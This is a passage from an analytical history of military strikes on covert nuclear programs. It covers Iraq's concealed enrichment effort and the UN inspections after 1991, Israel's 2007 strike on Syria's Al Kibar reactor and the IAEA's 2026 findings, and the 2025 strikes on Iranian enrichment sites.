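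A rival group worked on centrifuges. Its leader, Mahdi Obeidi, fell out with Jafar in 1987 and moved his staff to Rashidiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, where German experts helped them from 1988 to 1990. They planned to build a thousand centrifuges at a factory at Al Furat, enough to make 10 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year. Iraq also began designing a secret plutonium reactor in 1985, but dropped the project about three years later to free up money for enrichment. At Al Atheer, 40 miles south of Baghdad, engineers were preparing to design and make the weapon itself. Reiter cites Albright's estimate that the enrichment plants would have supplied enough uranium for two bombs by 1995 and for three a year by 1997.

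After invading Kuwait, Saddam's government wanted a bomb much sooner, and in mid-August 1990 it ordered its scientists to build one within six months. They were to extract the uranium from highly enriched reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied, which was under IAEA safeguards, and enrich some of it further. Inspectors came only twice a year, so Iraq might have taken the fuel just after one visit and been most of the way to a bomb before the next. By January 1991 the work was several months behind. Albright thinks Iraq probably would not have had a device before that summer, and possibly not before the end of the year. A missile warhead would have taken much longer, because the design was about 120 cm across and Iraq's Al Hussein missile needed one of 70 to 80 cm.

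### How it escaped notice

Osirak had been a single large target at a known location. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), the official study of the 1991 air campaign, concludes that Iraq reorganized its program after the raid to withstand accurate bombing. Iraq pursued three enrichment methods at once, none of which needed a reactor, at sites it could disperse and disguise. According to Reiter, the KGB taught the Iraqis how to hide a factory's heat from reconnaissance and how to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the structure standing.

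Iraq also stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on Jafar's advice. He told Saddam that leaving would look like a confession and that it was better to "stay inside and learn how to deceive them."

Hiding the program was not very hard, because inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared. In *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, Thorne (1992), a member of the agency's Iraq team, says that inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year to see two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, and some of the secret work went on in the rest.

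Iraq even misused a reactor that inspectors visited. It irradiated material in its Soviet-built reactor at Tuwaitha and separated about five grams of plutonium from that material in three batches, according to extracts from IAEA reports on the Federation of American Scientists' page *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. This is weak evidence against the view that inspectors would have caught Iraq making plutonium at Osirak, though a bomb would have needed about 1,600 times as much.

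Missing the enrichment plants was a different kind of failure, because foreign intelligence services were free to look anywhere. They were watching for centrifuges and imports of centrifuge parts, but the plants used calutrons. The United States had given up calutrons after World War II as too expensive, and few analysts expected another country to revive them. Thorne objects to calling the process obsolete, because computers and particle accelerators had transformed the relevant engineering and Iraq did not much care about the cost.

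A calutron plant uses so much electricity that its power supply should have given Tarmiya away, but Iraq ran the cables underground, where overhead photographs could not show them. Iraq said the plant made transformers. According to the Air Force survey, many of the secret sites lacked the heavy security that made Tuwaitha conspicuous. FAS describes how Iraq also gave single sites several names and kept its projects separate, so that an analyst who found a reference to one project could not easily connect it to a building.

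### What the bombing hit

On 16 January 1991, the eve of the air war, the target list contained two nuclear sites, the Tuwaitha complex and a uranium mine at Al Qaim in the far west. Tuwaitha was among the best-defended places in Iraq. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) reports that 56 F-16s attacked it with unguided bombs on the third day of the war, in a raid the Air Force later described as a failure, and that F-117 stealth aircraft followed with guided bombs. When Thorne's colleagues arrived in May, they found that every important building had been hit in the center.

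| Date | Nuclear sites known |
|---|---|
| 16 January 1991, the eve of the air war | 2 |
| End of February 1991, when the war stopped | 8 |
| End of October 1991, after seven inspections | 21 |

As the war ended, the Defense Intelligence Agency rated five of the eight known nuclear sites as destroyed, two as damaged and one as still working. That was a fair assessment of the listed sites, but the list included fewer than half of the sites in Iraq's program. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, reports a similar wartime tally for nuclear, biological and chemical sites together, with 16 of 21 destroyed. Battle damage assessment can show what happened to known targets, but these figures were easy to mistake for a measure of how much of Iraq's program was left.

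Some of the bombs did more damage to the nuclear program than their planners realized. Aircraft wrecked Ash Sharqat, which was 85% complete, because the Americans suspected it was connected with missiles. Planners added Tarmiya to the target list during the war as a suspected nuclear site, and Al Atheer only in the last days. The intelligence agencies' study of 2000 lists 22 facilities connected with Iraq's nuclear or radiological weapons work, and bombs damaged at least 13 of them. Aircraft never attacked the centrifuge sites at Rashidiya and Al Furat. A Pentagon spokesman said in October 1991 that Al Furat had looked like an ordinary industrial plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991). Missing Al Furat mattered little at the time because it was still an empty shell, but missing Rashidiya was more serious because the centrifuge specialists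 worked there.

The coalition could not be sure of hitting the most important equipment and material, even at sites it knew well. At the height of the bombing, Iraqi staff took the irradiated reactor fuel out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland, and they moved critical machinery into nearby fields. The U.S. Air Force survey concluded that the bombing had no more than "inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for a bomb. It attributed this to poor intelligence and to the planners' failure to consider how Iraq might hide or move equipment and material once an attack began.

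The coalition did even worse against mobile missile launchers. It made about 1,460 strikes on missile targets of all kinds, and aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers, more than twice as many as US intelligence thought Iraq had. Afterward the survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any. Iraq had moved its launchers to hiding places before the war and set out decoys. UN observers on the ground could not tell some of the decoys from real launchers at more than 25 yards.

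### The trucks and the parking lot

In April 1991 Iraq accepted UN Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons and let the IAEA inspect these items, then destroy or remove them. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had the same task for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM could also choose additional sites for the IAEA to inspect, so the inspectors no longer depended on Iraq to tell them where to go.

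In its first declaration, Iraq denied having any material usable in weapons. In a second, nine days later, it listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and the reactor fuel that the IAEA already knew about, but left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Al Atheer and the centrifuge sites.

The first team, 35 people including bomb-disposal experts, arrived in mid-May. Iraqi officials readily showed it the buried fuel. But someone had stripped the suspicious buildings at Tuwaitha, wrecked some further after the bombing and scattered rubble from elsewhere over the remains. At Tarmiya the inspectors noticed rows of identical electrical cabinets and a power supply far too large for a transformer factory, but they couldn't say what the equipment was for. After the team returned, veterans of the American wartime calutron program studied photographs of the buildings, at about the time reports of an Iraqi calutron effort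 reached the IAEA.

Just after the first team left, satellite or aerial photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha and carting them off. In late June the second team followed the discs to a military camp, where guards kept it out for three days. By then the discs were gone. Three days later the inspectors arrived unannounced at another camp. While their colleagues argued at the gate, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others chased it by car onto a motorway and came upon nearly a hundred heavy trucks. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. The drivers had left in such a hurry that some loads were only half covered, and the inspectors photographed the discs, which were calutron magnets.

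On 7 July, under threat of action by the Security Council, Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and to separating plutonium. It also admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, some from its own phosphate ore and some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. It still denied that any of this was for a weapon.

The documents that disproved this were in two office buildings in central Baghdad. Intelligence sources had directed the sixth inspection team to the buildings, and in late September it found a large store of papers that the Iraqis had failed to remove. On 23 September Iraqi officials took most of the documents back by force, though the inspectors kept some. The officials held the documents for six hours and removed the weapons design group's files. When the inspectors seized more documents the next day, Iraq refused to let them leave the parking lot with the papers. They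 stayed there until 28 September while television crews broadcast the standoff around the world. One of the papers was a progress report on an implosion weapon. In October Iraq admitted that it had studied weapon design, and a week later it admitted that Al Atheer was for making weapons.

Destroying the program was slower, duller work. Thorne describes Iraqi workers pouring concrete into laboratory glove boxes while an inspector watched. The IAEA says its teams blew up more than 50,000 square meters of buildings and disposed of some 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tons of special alloys. Most of this was complete by November 1992. The reactor fuel, the only material in Iraq that could have been made into a bomb quickly, left the country in five shipments, the last in February 1994.

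### What the inspectors had missed

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled the country. The government assumed he would reveal what he knew, so it decided to disclose the material first. It handed the IAEA more than half a million pages of documents, 17 tonnes of the high-strength steel used in centrifuges and enough carbon fiber for over 1,000 machines, and claimed that Kamel had hidden it all without permission. The inspectors had not known until then about the 1990 plan to turn the reactor fuel into a bomb.

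The inspectors had been free to go anywhere in Iraq for four years. An Iraqi paper that the IAEA circulated in 1997 put their effort at 5,057 working days, not counting routine monitoring. They had still missed a large archive and the parts for a small enrichment plant. But documents and parts are much easier to hide than a working plant, and nothing that emerged in 1995 showed that Iraq had been enriching uranium since the war.

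By then long-term monitoring was under way. From August 1994 inspectors visited known and new sites without notice, questioned staff at work, and sampled air, water and vegetation for traces of nuclear material. Between 1996 and late 1997 they made more than 40 joint inspections with UNSCOM of factories capable of nuclear work and found nothing prohibited, according to an agency report published by the UN (1997). The monitoring ended in December 1998, when the inspectors left Iraq.

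The IAEA also changed how it worked in other countries, through the Additional Protocol. Hans Blix, the agency's head, told the UN General Assembly in 1997 that the protocol would give the inspection system "added teeth" (IAEA, *Statement To The Fifty-second Session Of The United Nations General Assembly*). A state that accepts it must report its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of enrichment equipment, including electromagnetic separators. Inspectors may visit, at short notice, places the state has not declared as nuclear sites and take environmental samples. These powers would have made it much harder for Iraq to explain Tarmiya away. But the protocol gives inspectors much less access than Iraq accepted after its defeat, and Iraq in the 1980s could have declined to sign it.

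### The opposite mistake

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and could build a bomb by the end of the decade, but Iraq had not restarted the program. Much of the case rested on aluminum tubes that the CIA believed were centrifuge parts. Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets, as some centrifuge specialists in the US government suspected at the time.

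The error was partly a reaction to 1991. Iraq had hidden an enormous program, lied about it for months and held back documents for four more years. It had kept many of its weapons teams together after the war, in what one inspector called "unreal career fields". It also said it had destroyed some equipment and papers itself, but could not prove it. Analysts had learned from 1991 that a lack of evidence did not mean Iraq had no program, and there were now no inspectors in the country to gather evidence. Even Albright, who knew the program well, wrote in October 2002 that the inspectors' absence raised deep concern that Iraq was making steady progress toward a weapon.

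The IAEA had been more careful. In 1998 it reported no sign that Iraq could still make useful amounts of weapons material, but warned that no countrywide search could rule out small, easily hidden items. Policymakers could cite either the finding or the warning. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and by early March 2003 the agency had told the Security Council that it saw no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Blix, who by then led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had reached a similar view in February. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. According to the Acronym Institute, more than 1,200 British and American experts with access to any site they chose later confirmed Blix's view.

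In 2003 the inspectors had much better evidence than the foreign intelligence agencies. The inspectors could enter suspect buildings, take samples and return the next week, while the agencies relied largely on purchase orders, satellite pictures and defectors. The inspectors' evidence was also better than it had been before 1991, when Iraq chose what they saw.

### What ended the program

Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group's postwar search, said in October 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and that there was no evidence it had resumed, RFE/RL reported. The group found no work on weapon design after 1991. This doesn't quite match the IAEA's record, which shows that Iraq hid centrifuge materials and documents until 1995. Albright also believes that Iraq tried to revive part of the program in the spring of 1991, until the first inspection stopped it. Iraq seems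 to have stopped building a bomb in 1991 but kept what it would need to start again. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam still wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions were gone, mainly because of Iran.

The bombing deserves more credit than the Air Force survey gave it. The survey was written in 1993, two years before Iraq revealed the crash plan, and Albright says the air campaign halted that plan. If he is right, the bombing stopped Iraq's fastest route to a weapon, though no one in the coalition knew the route existed. The bombing also wrecked both electromagnetic plants. But Iraq still had the reactor fuel, the centrifuge specialists and most of its equipment. If the war had ended without inspections, Iraq could have gone back to work on the fuel within months, and outsiders would have believed that most of its nuclear sites were destroyed.

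Inspectors found the rest and got rid of it, with considerable help from foreign intelligence. They could do so only because Iraq had lost a war. No government would otherwise have let foreigners blow up its factories and search its offices, and even Iraq gave way in July 1991 only under pressure from the Security Council. Resolution 687 also kept the ban on Iraqi oil exports in place until Iraq disarmed. By early 1997 Iraq had forgone more than $100 billion in oil revenue, according to the Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1997). Saddam concealed things throughout, but the lost revenue gave him a strong reason not to be caught rebuilding.

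The years after 1998 help to separate the effect of sanctions from that of inspections. Iraq had no inspectors for nearly four years, and the program did not come back. Inspectors had already removed the fuel and the machinery, and Iraq's ability to rebuild kept declining as its scientists moved on and its equipment aged. Duelfer told a US Senate committee that sanctions had constrained Iraq and changed Saddam's behavior, because getting rid of them was his main objective. According to the Arms Control Association, he also thought sanctions could not have lasted. The Security Council had intended monitoring to continue after they ended. The invasion made it impossible to find out whether monitoring alone would have held Saddam back, with oil money coming in again and many of his scientists still in the country.

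## What did the 2007 strike on Syria's reactor at Al Kibar take, and did a program survive it?

On 6 September 2007, Israel bombed a Syrian plutonium reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, about six years after construction began. American intelligence agencies had not identified the reactor during the years when they wrongly believed that neighboring Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. Syria counted on outsiders not knowing what the reactor was, instead of putting it deep under rock as Iran did at Fordow.

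### A reactor inside a plain building

Much of the public evidence comes from the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of a press session held seven months after the raid. The officials described a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor, in which graphite slows the neutrons and carbon dioxide carries off the heat. Such a reactor runs on natural uranium, so its owner doesn't need to import enriched fuel. France had refused to sell Iraq a reactor of this type in the 1970s. Only North Korea had built one in the previous 35 years, and Syria's closely resembled the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon.

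The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) estimates the reactor's thermal power at 25 megawatts or more. By the usual rule of thumb for reactors that burn natural uranium, it would have made about 8 kg of plutonium a year, enough for one bomb, if it had run 90% of the time.

Syria disguised the reactor building. After the reactor hall went up, builders added thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid its similar outline to the reactor at Yongbyon. The building sat partly below ground in a canyon, and an earth bank blocked the view from the canyon floor. Pipes brought river water to an underground tank. Syria also buried the high-voltage equipment, much as Iraq had buried the power cables at Tarmiya.

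### How American analysts identified it

The first clues came in 2001, when the United States learned of dealings between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrian officials. Analysts reviewed older reports and concluded that the dealings had probably begun in 1997. By 2003 they thought the dealings probably concerned nuclear work, but they had no location. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere around Deir ez-Zor, searched satellite images of the region, and found a large unidentified building near the river. By the time they had a good picture of it, its outer shell was complete, and they could see no heavy power supply, ventilation or cooling system that would suggest a reactor.

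In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained several dozen handheld photographs, taken inside and outside the building at different stages of construction. They showed a steel liner, a concrete reactor vessel, and a pattern of tubes for fuel and control rods that resembled Yongbyon's. Analysts still had to prove that the photographs showed this particular building. They followed one sequence of photographs from a crawlspace to a wall, a window and a ventilation duct, then found the same duct coming out of the same window in the satellite image. The officials wouldn't say who took the photographs, or whether another country's intelligence service had supplied them.

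The analysts also considered innocent uses. No power lines left the site, so it was not a power station. It lacked the fuel tanks and turbines of an oil-fired plant, and the pipes that irrigation or water treatment would need. As a research reactor, it would have been worse than the facilities Syria already had.

Satellite images alone could not have shown that the building was a reactor, since analysts had looked at it for a year or more without knowing what it was. The IAEA learned about Al Kibar only after the building was destroyed, even though Syria belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a small research reactor under safeguards.

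### High confidence in a reactor, low confidence in a weapon

American intelligence agencies gave President George W. Bush four conclusions. The officials later described how confident the agencies had been in each when Israel struck.

| Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear matters | High |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher after the strike |
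| The reactor was meant for a weapons program | Low |

The officials insisted that they believed the fourth conclusion, and rated it "low" because they had little direct evidence. They had not detected any work on a weapon, and there was no reprocessing plant near Al Kibar to separate the plutonium. When a reporter objected that the reactor made no sense without such a plant, an official agreed. The officials had reached the conclusion by elimination, because they could think of no other use for the plutonium and no other reason for Syria to accept the expense and political risk. They said that previous experience had taught them to separate evidence from assessment, presumably a reference to Iraq.

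The missing reprocessing plant is weaker evidence than it looks. Syria could have planned to build one later, since a reactor has to run for months before it produces any plutonium worth separating. It could also have hidden a small plant elsewhere.

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to attack the reactor, and Bush refused, according to Amos Yadlin in *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Tel Aviv research institute INSS. Yadlin was head of Israeli military intelligence in 2007. The American officials said the administration had considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force to get Syria to dismantle or permanently disable the reactor. Israel considered the reactor too serious a threat for that approach, and it didn't ask for or receive American approval for its own strike. The officials added that the United States had shared intelligence with its partners but had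 not helped with targeting.

The two governments agreed on what the building was, but they seem to have differed over how much proof of intent an attack required and how long diplomacy could safely take. Through diplomacy, Syria would have learned that its reactor had been discovered when it was close to starting up, and might have hurried to start it.

### Why September 2007?

In early August 2007 Syria finished the pump house and the pipeline to the river, the last work that a satellite could see. The officials thought weeks or months of testing were likely, but they had to assume Syria could switch the reactor on at any time. Israel attacked about a month later, before Syria had loaded any fuel. As at Osirak, bombing the reactor after start-up would have risked fallout, and this reactor stood beside a river that flows into Iraq.

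According to Yadlin, a reactor is easy to attack early in construction, but few foreign governments would accept then that an attack was justified. By the time they would, the reactor may be running, which makes it too late to attack. At Al Kibar, only a few months separated proof from possible start-up. If the photographs had arrived a year later, Israel might have faced a working reactor.

The strike required less force than later strikes did. Yadlin considers the Osirak raid far more complicated. The bombs at Al Kibar brought down the central hall, the light outer walls and the roof. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) called the reactor "damaged beyond repair", but its heavy concrete parts were still standing, and Syria had to blow them up itself.

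### A silence that suited both sides

According to Yadlin, Israel's planners worried most that the strike might lead to war. Syria shared a border with Israel, had missiles and chemical weapons, and had gained confidence from what the region saw as Hezbollah's victory over Israel in 2006. So Israel told its main allies privately but said nothing in public. Yadlin argues that this silence gave Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, "room for denial" and spared him the need to respond. Israel formally acknowledged the raid only in March 2018.

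The United States kept quiet for the same reason. The officials said that public confirmation would have put Syria under great pressure to retaliate. The administration briefed 22 members of Congress in September and October 2007, but didn't tell the rest of Congress or the press until April 2008. The Washington Times (2008) reported that leading members of Congress complained about a "veil of secrecy".

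Assad denied that Israel had destroyed a nuclear facility, and he did not strike back. Retaliating would have drawn attention to the reactor, which Syria had broken its safeguards agreement by not declaring. He may also have feared losing a war, and nobody outside his circle knows how much Israel's silence affected his decision. Yadlin calls that silence wise, but he was closely involved in the strategy. Iraq did not retaliate at the time for the 1981 raid either, even though Begin claimed it openly. But Iraq was then fighting Iran and had neither a border with Israel nor missiles that could reach it. Syria had the means to respond, which makes it more plausible that deniability mattered there.

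This kind of deniability depends on the target being secret. A government can hardly deny that a strike hit a nuclear plant if inspectors already visit it.

The silence also gave Syria time to destroy evidence. Within days workers were covering the ruins with tarpaulins and removing equipment, often at night. They demolished what was left on 10 October and had buried it by the end of the month. Later they put a light metal building on top. The IAEA received no information about the site until 2008. In its 2011 report, the agency regretted that it had not been told sooner and that force was used before it could establish the facts.

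### What inspectors could still find

Syria allowed the IAEA one visit to the site, in June 2008. Syria told the inspectors that the destroyed building had been a military building connected with missiles, and that the area had too little electricity for a reactor. But the inspectors found buried high-voltage equipment and saw all the river pumps running.

Their samples contained traces of graphite, stainless steel and chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli munitions, but the IAEA thought this improbable because of the particles' shape and how they were spread over the site. The steel and graphite were weaker evidence, since the steel also had non-nuclear uses and the graphite particles were too small to test for reactor-grade purity.

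Syria said the pumps served a water treatment plant about 5 km to the east, but no pipe connected them to it before the raid. Instead, one pipe carried river water to the building and another led back to the river downstream, which fits how a reactor is cooled. After the raid, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and laid a new pipe to the treatment plant.

In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The agency relied partly on photographs and satellite images from governments that had already concluded it was a reactor, but its own samples, commercial satellite pictures, a radar image it had bought, and what its inspectors had seen of the pumps all supported the same conclusion. That June its governing board found Syria in breach of its obligations and referred it to the UN Security Council, as Nuclear Engineering International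 reported. The agency still could not determine the purpose of three other sites allegedly linked to the reactor.

### What Syria opened after 2024

The inquiry then made little progress for more than a decade. The *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Syria* (2025) attributes its restart to visits to the three related sites, which began in 2024. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government agreed to let inspectors into suspected former nuclear sites. On 17 July 2026, the government wrote to the IAEA about a site the agency had not known about.

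Inspectors went there in August. They had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Some 55 tonnes of it was in finished fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The IAEA concluded that Assad's government had run an undeclared plant to make the fuel. Excavation at Al Kibar had exposed cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. Inspectors saw no nuclear material or equipment at two other places they visited, but in early September they were still waiting for sample results.

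This filled the largest gap in the American account of 2008. When a reporter asked then where Syria would get its uranium, the officials had no answer they could share. The core of the Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes of uranium, so Syria appears to have had a full load of fuel ready. According to The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons* (2026), Grossi said that loading the fuel was the only step left.

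The new findings support part of the fourth American conclusion. Grossi called the reactor's design "very efficient" at producing material for weapons, but added that "intentions cannot be judged". The IAEA said Syria had failed to report the reactor, the fuel plant and the fuel store, but did not list a reprocessing plant. After 19 years and much better access, there is still little evidence of a complete weapons program.

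On 9 September 2026 the agency's board voted unanimously to end the investigation (Liechtenstein 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear*). Britain supported the decision but noted in its statement to the board that the origin of the material was still unexplained (Farrey 2026, *Syria*).

### Did anything survive the strike?

The fuel survived, and the IAEA did not know about it for almost 19 years, though Israel found out sooner. Israeli officials say their air force bombed the entrances to Site 99 soon after Assad fell, to keep people out. Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026) suggests that Site 99 is the store the inspectors visited. This isn't certain, because an American official said the material at Site 99 included yellowcake, a uranium powder, while the inspectors reported metal.

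The leftover material has caused a new dispute. Israel threatened to strike Site 99 again before the United States brokered a deal to remove the material, according to Ynet's *IAEA to remove nuclear material from secret Syrian site* (2026). Days later, Syria's foreign minister said it would stay in the country for peaceful use. Grossi has left the decision to Syria and says the agency only needs to know where the uranium is.

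The raid destroyed the only facility Syria had for using its uranium fuel. To make a bomb from the fuel, Syria would then have needed either another reactor and a reprocessing plant, or a centrifuge plant. Making enough 90% enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium, so the fuel rods contained enough for roughly ten bombs. But there is no public evidence that Syria had a centrifuge plant.

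It is unclear why Assad kept the fuel. He may have wanted to be able to try again. He may also have had no safe way to get rid of it, since declaring 55 tonnes of reactor fuel would have meant admitting the reactor had existed.

### Why Syria did not build another reactor

Nobody has reported a second Syrian reactor. The lack of reports would have meant little before 2024, because outsiders had missed so much else, but it means more now that a government with no reason to protect Assad's secrets has opened his sites.

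One explanation is that Syria depended on North Korea and lost its supplier. But a senior North Korean delegation traveled to Syria shortly after the raid, and American officials thought North Korean advisers had probably helped assess the damage. They also believed North Korea had done the work for cash, a motive the bombing did not remove. Publicity may have been a bigger obstacle, because from April 2008 the United States was using the affair to press North Korea in nuclear negotiations, which would have made a second sale much riskier.

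Syria may also have lacked the expertise to continue alone. There is no sign that it had anything like the thousands of scientists Iraq put to work after Osirak. The fuel plant shows that Syria's program was more than an imported reactor, but North Koreans may have run the plant. A photograph from the 2008 briefing, taken in Syria, shows the head of Yongbyon's fuel factory with the head of the Syrian atomic energy commission. The uranium may also have been foreign. The only known Syrian source was a pilot plant at Homs that extracted yellowcake from phosphoric acid. Inspectors saw hundreds of kilograms there in 2004, less than a hundredth of what the hidden store held.

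The loss of its only reactor probably explains more. The reactor had taken about six years to build, so even if Syria had started on a replacement the day after the raid, with the same help, it would have finished around the end of 2013. It would also have had to hide the work from Israel, which had just shown that it would attack, and from inspectors who were asking about every related site. One purchasing record suggests that Syria didn't try. Between 2002 and 2006 its atomic energy commission bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. After the raid, the commission told the supplier to stop deliveries before the order was complete. Syria said the barite was for hospitals, but it could have used the rest in a new reactor if it had been building one.

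The civil war began in 2011, so it can't explain the first three and a half years of the pause, but it does explain why the pause became permanent. Yadlin himself attributes the length of the delay in both Iraq and Syria to later events that diverted money and attention, and says the war ensured that Syria's program would not resume for decades. Without the war, the raid might have delayed the program by six or seven years, and Assad would have had a load of fuel available at the end of that time.

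During the war, the Islamic State seized the area around Al Kibar. Yadlin argues that if Israel had left the reactor alone, the group could have obtained fissile material, perhaps even a weapon. A reactor that started in late 2007 and ran steadily until 2014 would have made roughly 50 kg of plutonium. Any plutonium still in spent fuel would have needed reprocessing, which was probably beyond the Islamic State. If Assad's government had already separated some, the danger would have been much greater. The risk Yadlin describes is a good reason to be glad the reactor was gone, but in 2007 Israel could not have foreseen the Islamic State's takeover.

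## What did it take to hit Fordow and Natanz in June 2025?

In Iraq and Syria, Israel had to destroy a single reactor in an ordinary building in each country. Iran's program in 2025 covered several sites, and the most important targets were underground centrifuge halls. Attacking the program took twelve days of Israeli air strikes and, on the tenth day, seven American bombers carrying 30,000-pound bombs that no other country has. Even then, the United States did not try to bomb the deepest tunnels.

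### Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan

Before the attack, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 full-size cascades at three declared enrichment plants, according to the IAEA. Two of the plants were at Natanz, about 200 miles south of Tehran. The main one has two underground halls, each roughly the size of four football pitches. *Osirak Redux?* (Raas and Long 2006) puts the halls 8 to 23 meters down, beneath several layers of concrete. The other, a smaller pilot plant, was partly above ground.

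Fordow, the third plant, has about a tenth of that floor space, but it lies inside a mountain near Qom, under 80 to 90 meters of rock. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, June 27, 2025*, its cascades had recently been making nearly 90% of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. American intelligence was already watching the construction when the United States, Britain and France revealed the site in September 2009.

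Isfahan had conversion, fuel and metal plants on the surface and tunnels nearby. US officials believed the tunnels held nearly 60% of Iran's enriched uranium, according to Bertrand and Cohen in *US did not use bunker-buster bombs on one of Iran's nuclear sites*. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA that it meant to open its fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel attacked first.

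Fordow and Natanz were already known to be enrichment plants, whereas American analysts had to prove what Al Kibar was. Inspectors had visited Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, so the attackers had a nearly current public count of the installed centrifuges. They had no such count of centrifuges in storage, because Iran had stopped letting inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops in February 2021. The IAEA says it can never reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made after that.

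### How close was Iran to a bomb?

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations by failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, most of them linked to work done before 2004. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Israel attacked early the next morning. It can't have planned an operation of that size overnight in response to the finding, but the finding made the attack easier to justify.

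Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said on 13 June that Iran could have a weapon within a year, perhaps within months. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. A reporter raised this at the Pentagon briefing on 22 June and asked what new intelligence the United States had. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, did not name any, but said the president had looked at all the information and concluded that the program was a threat (Iran Watch, *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*).

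Both assessments could be true, because Netanyahu was describing what Iran could do and the American agencies were describing what it had decided to do. Iran held enough uranium enriched to 60% for about nine bombs, and little work remained to bring it to weapons grade. So "within months" was a reasonable estimate if Iran chose to build a bomb, but there was no public evidence that it had made that choice.

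Unlike in 1981 and 2007, Israel did not have to strike before a start-up date, because an enrichment program doesn't have one. In 2006 Raas and Long thought the best time to strike Natanz would be after Iran had installed its centrifuges but before it had fed much uranium through them. By June 2025 that time had passed many years earlier, and Iran had about nine tonnes of enriched uranium in gas form.

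Delay had also made the task harder. Raas and Long estimated that Iran could make bomb material with fewer than 1,000 of the 50,000 centrifuges it planned for Natanz, so an attack had to destroy over 98% of them. By 2025, Iran could start from uranium enriched to 60%, so a single surviving cascade, less than 1% of its installed centrifuges, would have been enough.

On 12 June Iran also told the agency that it would replace the oldest centrifuges in six cascades at Fordow with a much more capable type, and the 60 days President Trump had allowed for negotiations had just run out. These were more immediate reasons to act, but neither explains why an attack was necessary in June and would have been too late in September.

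### Nine days of Israeli strikes

Israel began on 13 June by striking nuclear sites, military sites, senior commanders and nuclear scientists, according to Long War Journal's *US strike inflicts “severe damage and destruction” on 3 Iranian nuclear facilities* (2025). At Natanz, its aircraft destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant and struck the power supply. Cutting the power may damage centrifuges even in halls that no bomb has reached, because they spin so fast that a sudden loss of power can wreck them. At Isfahan, Israel hit the uranium conversion plant, the fuel plant, a chemical laboratory and a metal-processing plant, according to CSIS's *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran’s Nuclear Ambitions*.

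Over the following days Israel hit workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan that made centrifuge parts. It also struck the unfinished heavy-water reactor near Arak and the plant that made heavy water for it. The reactor contained no nuclear material, so bombing it carried no risk of fallout. Israel did not strike the working power reactor at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast.

The IAEA found signs in satellite images that bombs had gone directly into the underground halls at Natanz, and CSIS dates the first of these hits to 13 June, more than a week before the US strikes. Israel could therefore hit the underground halls at Natanz itself, but it couldn't do the same at Fordow, where satellite photographs from 14 June show no visible damage.

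Israel also helped clear the route. Its aircraft spent the week attacking Iranian air defenses and missile launchers, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Americans "took advantage" of this in choosing their approach. Raas and Long had considered a single Israeli raid with about 50 aircraft, and worried that losing just two of the 25 F-15s meant for Natanz could leave too few bombs for that target. A campaign of many days avoids this problem because aircraft can return to strike again.

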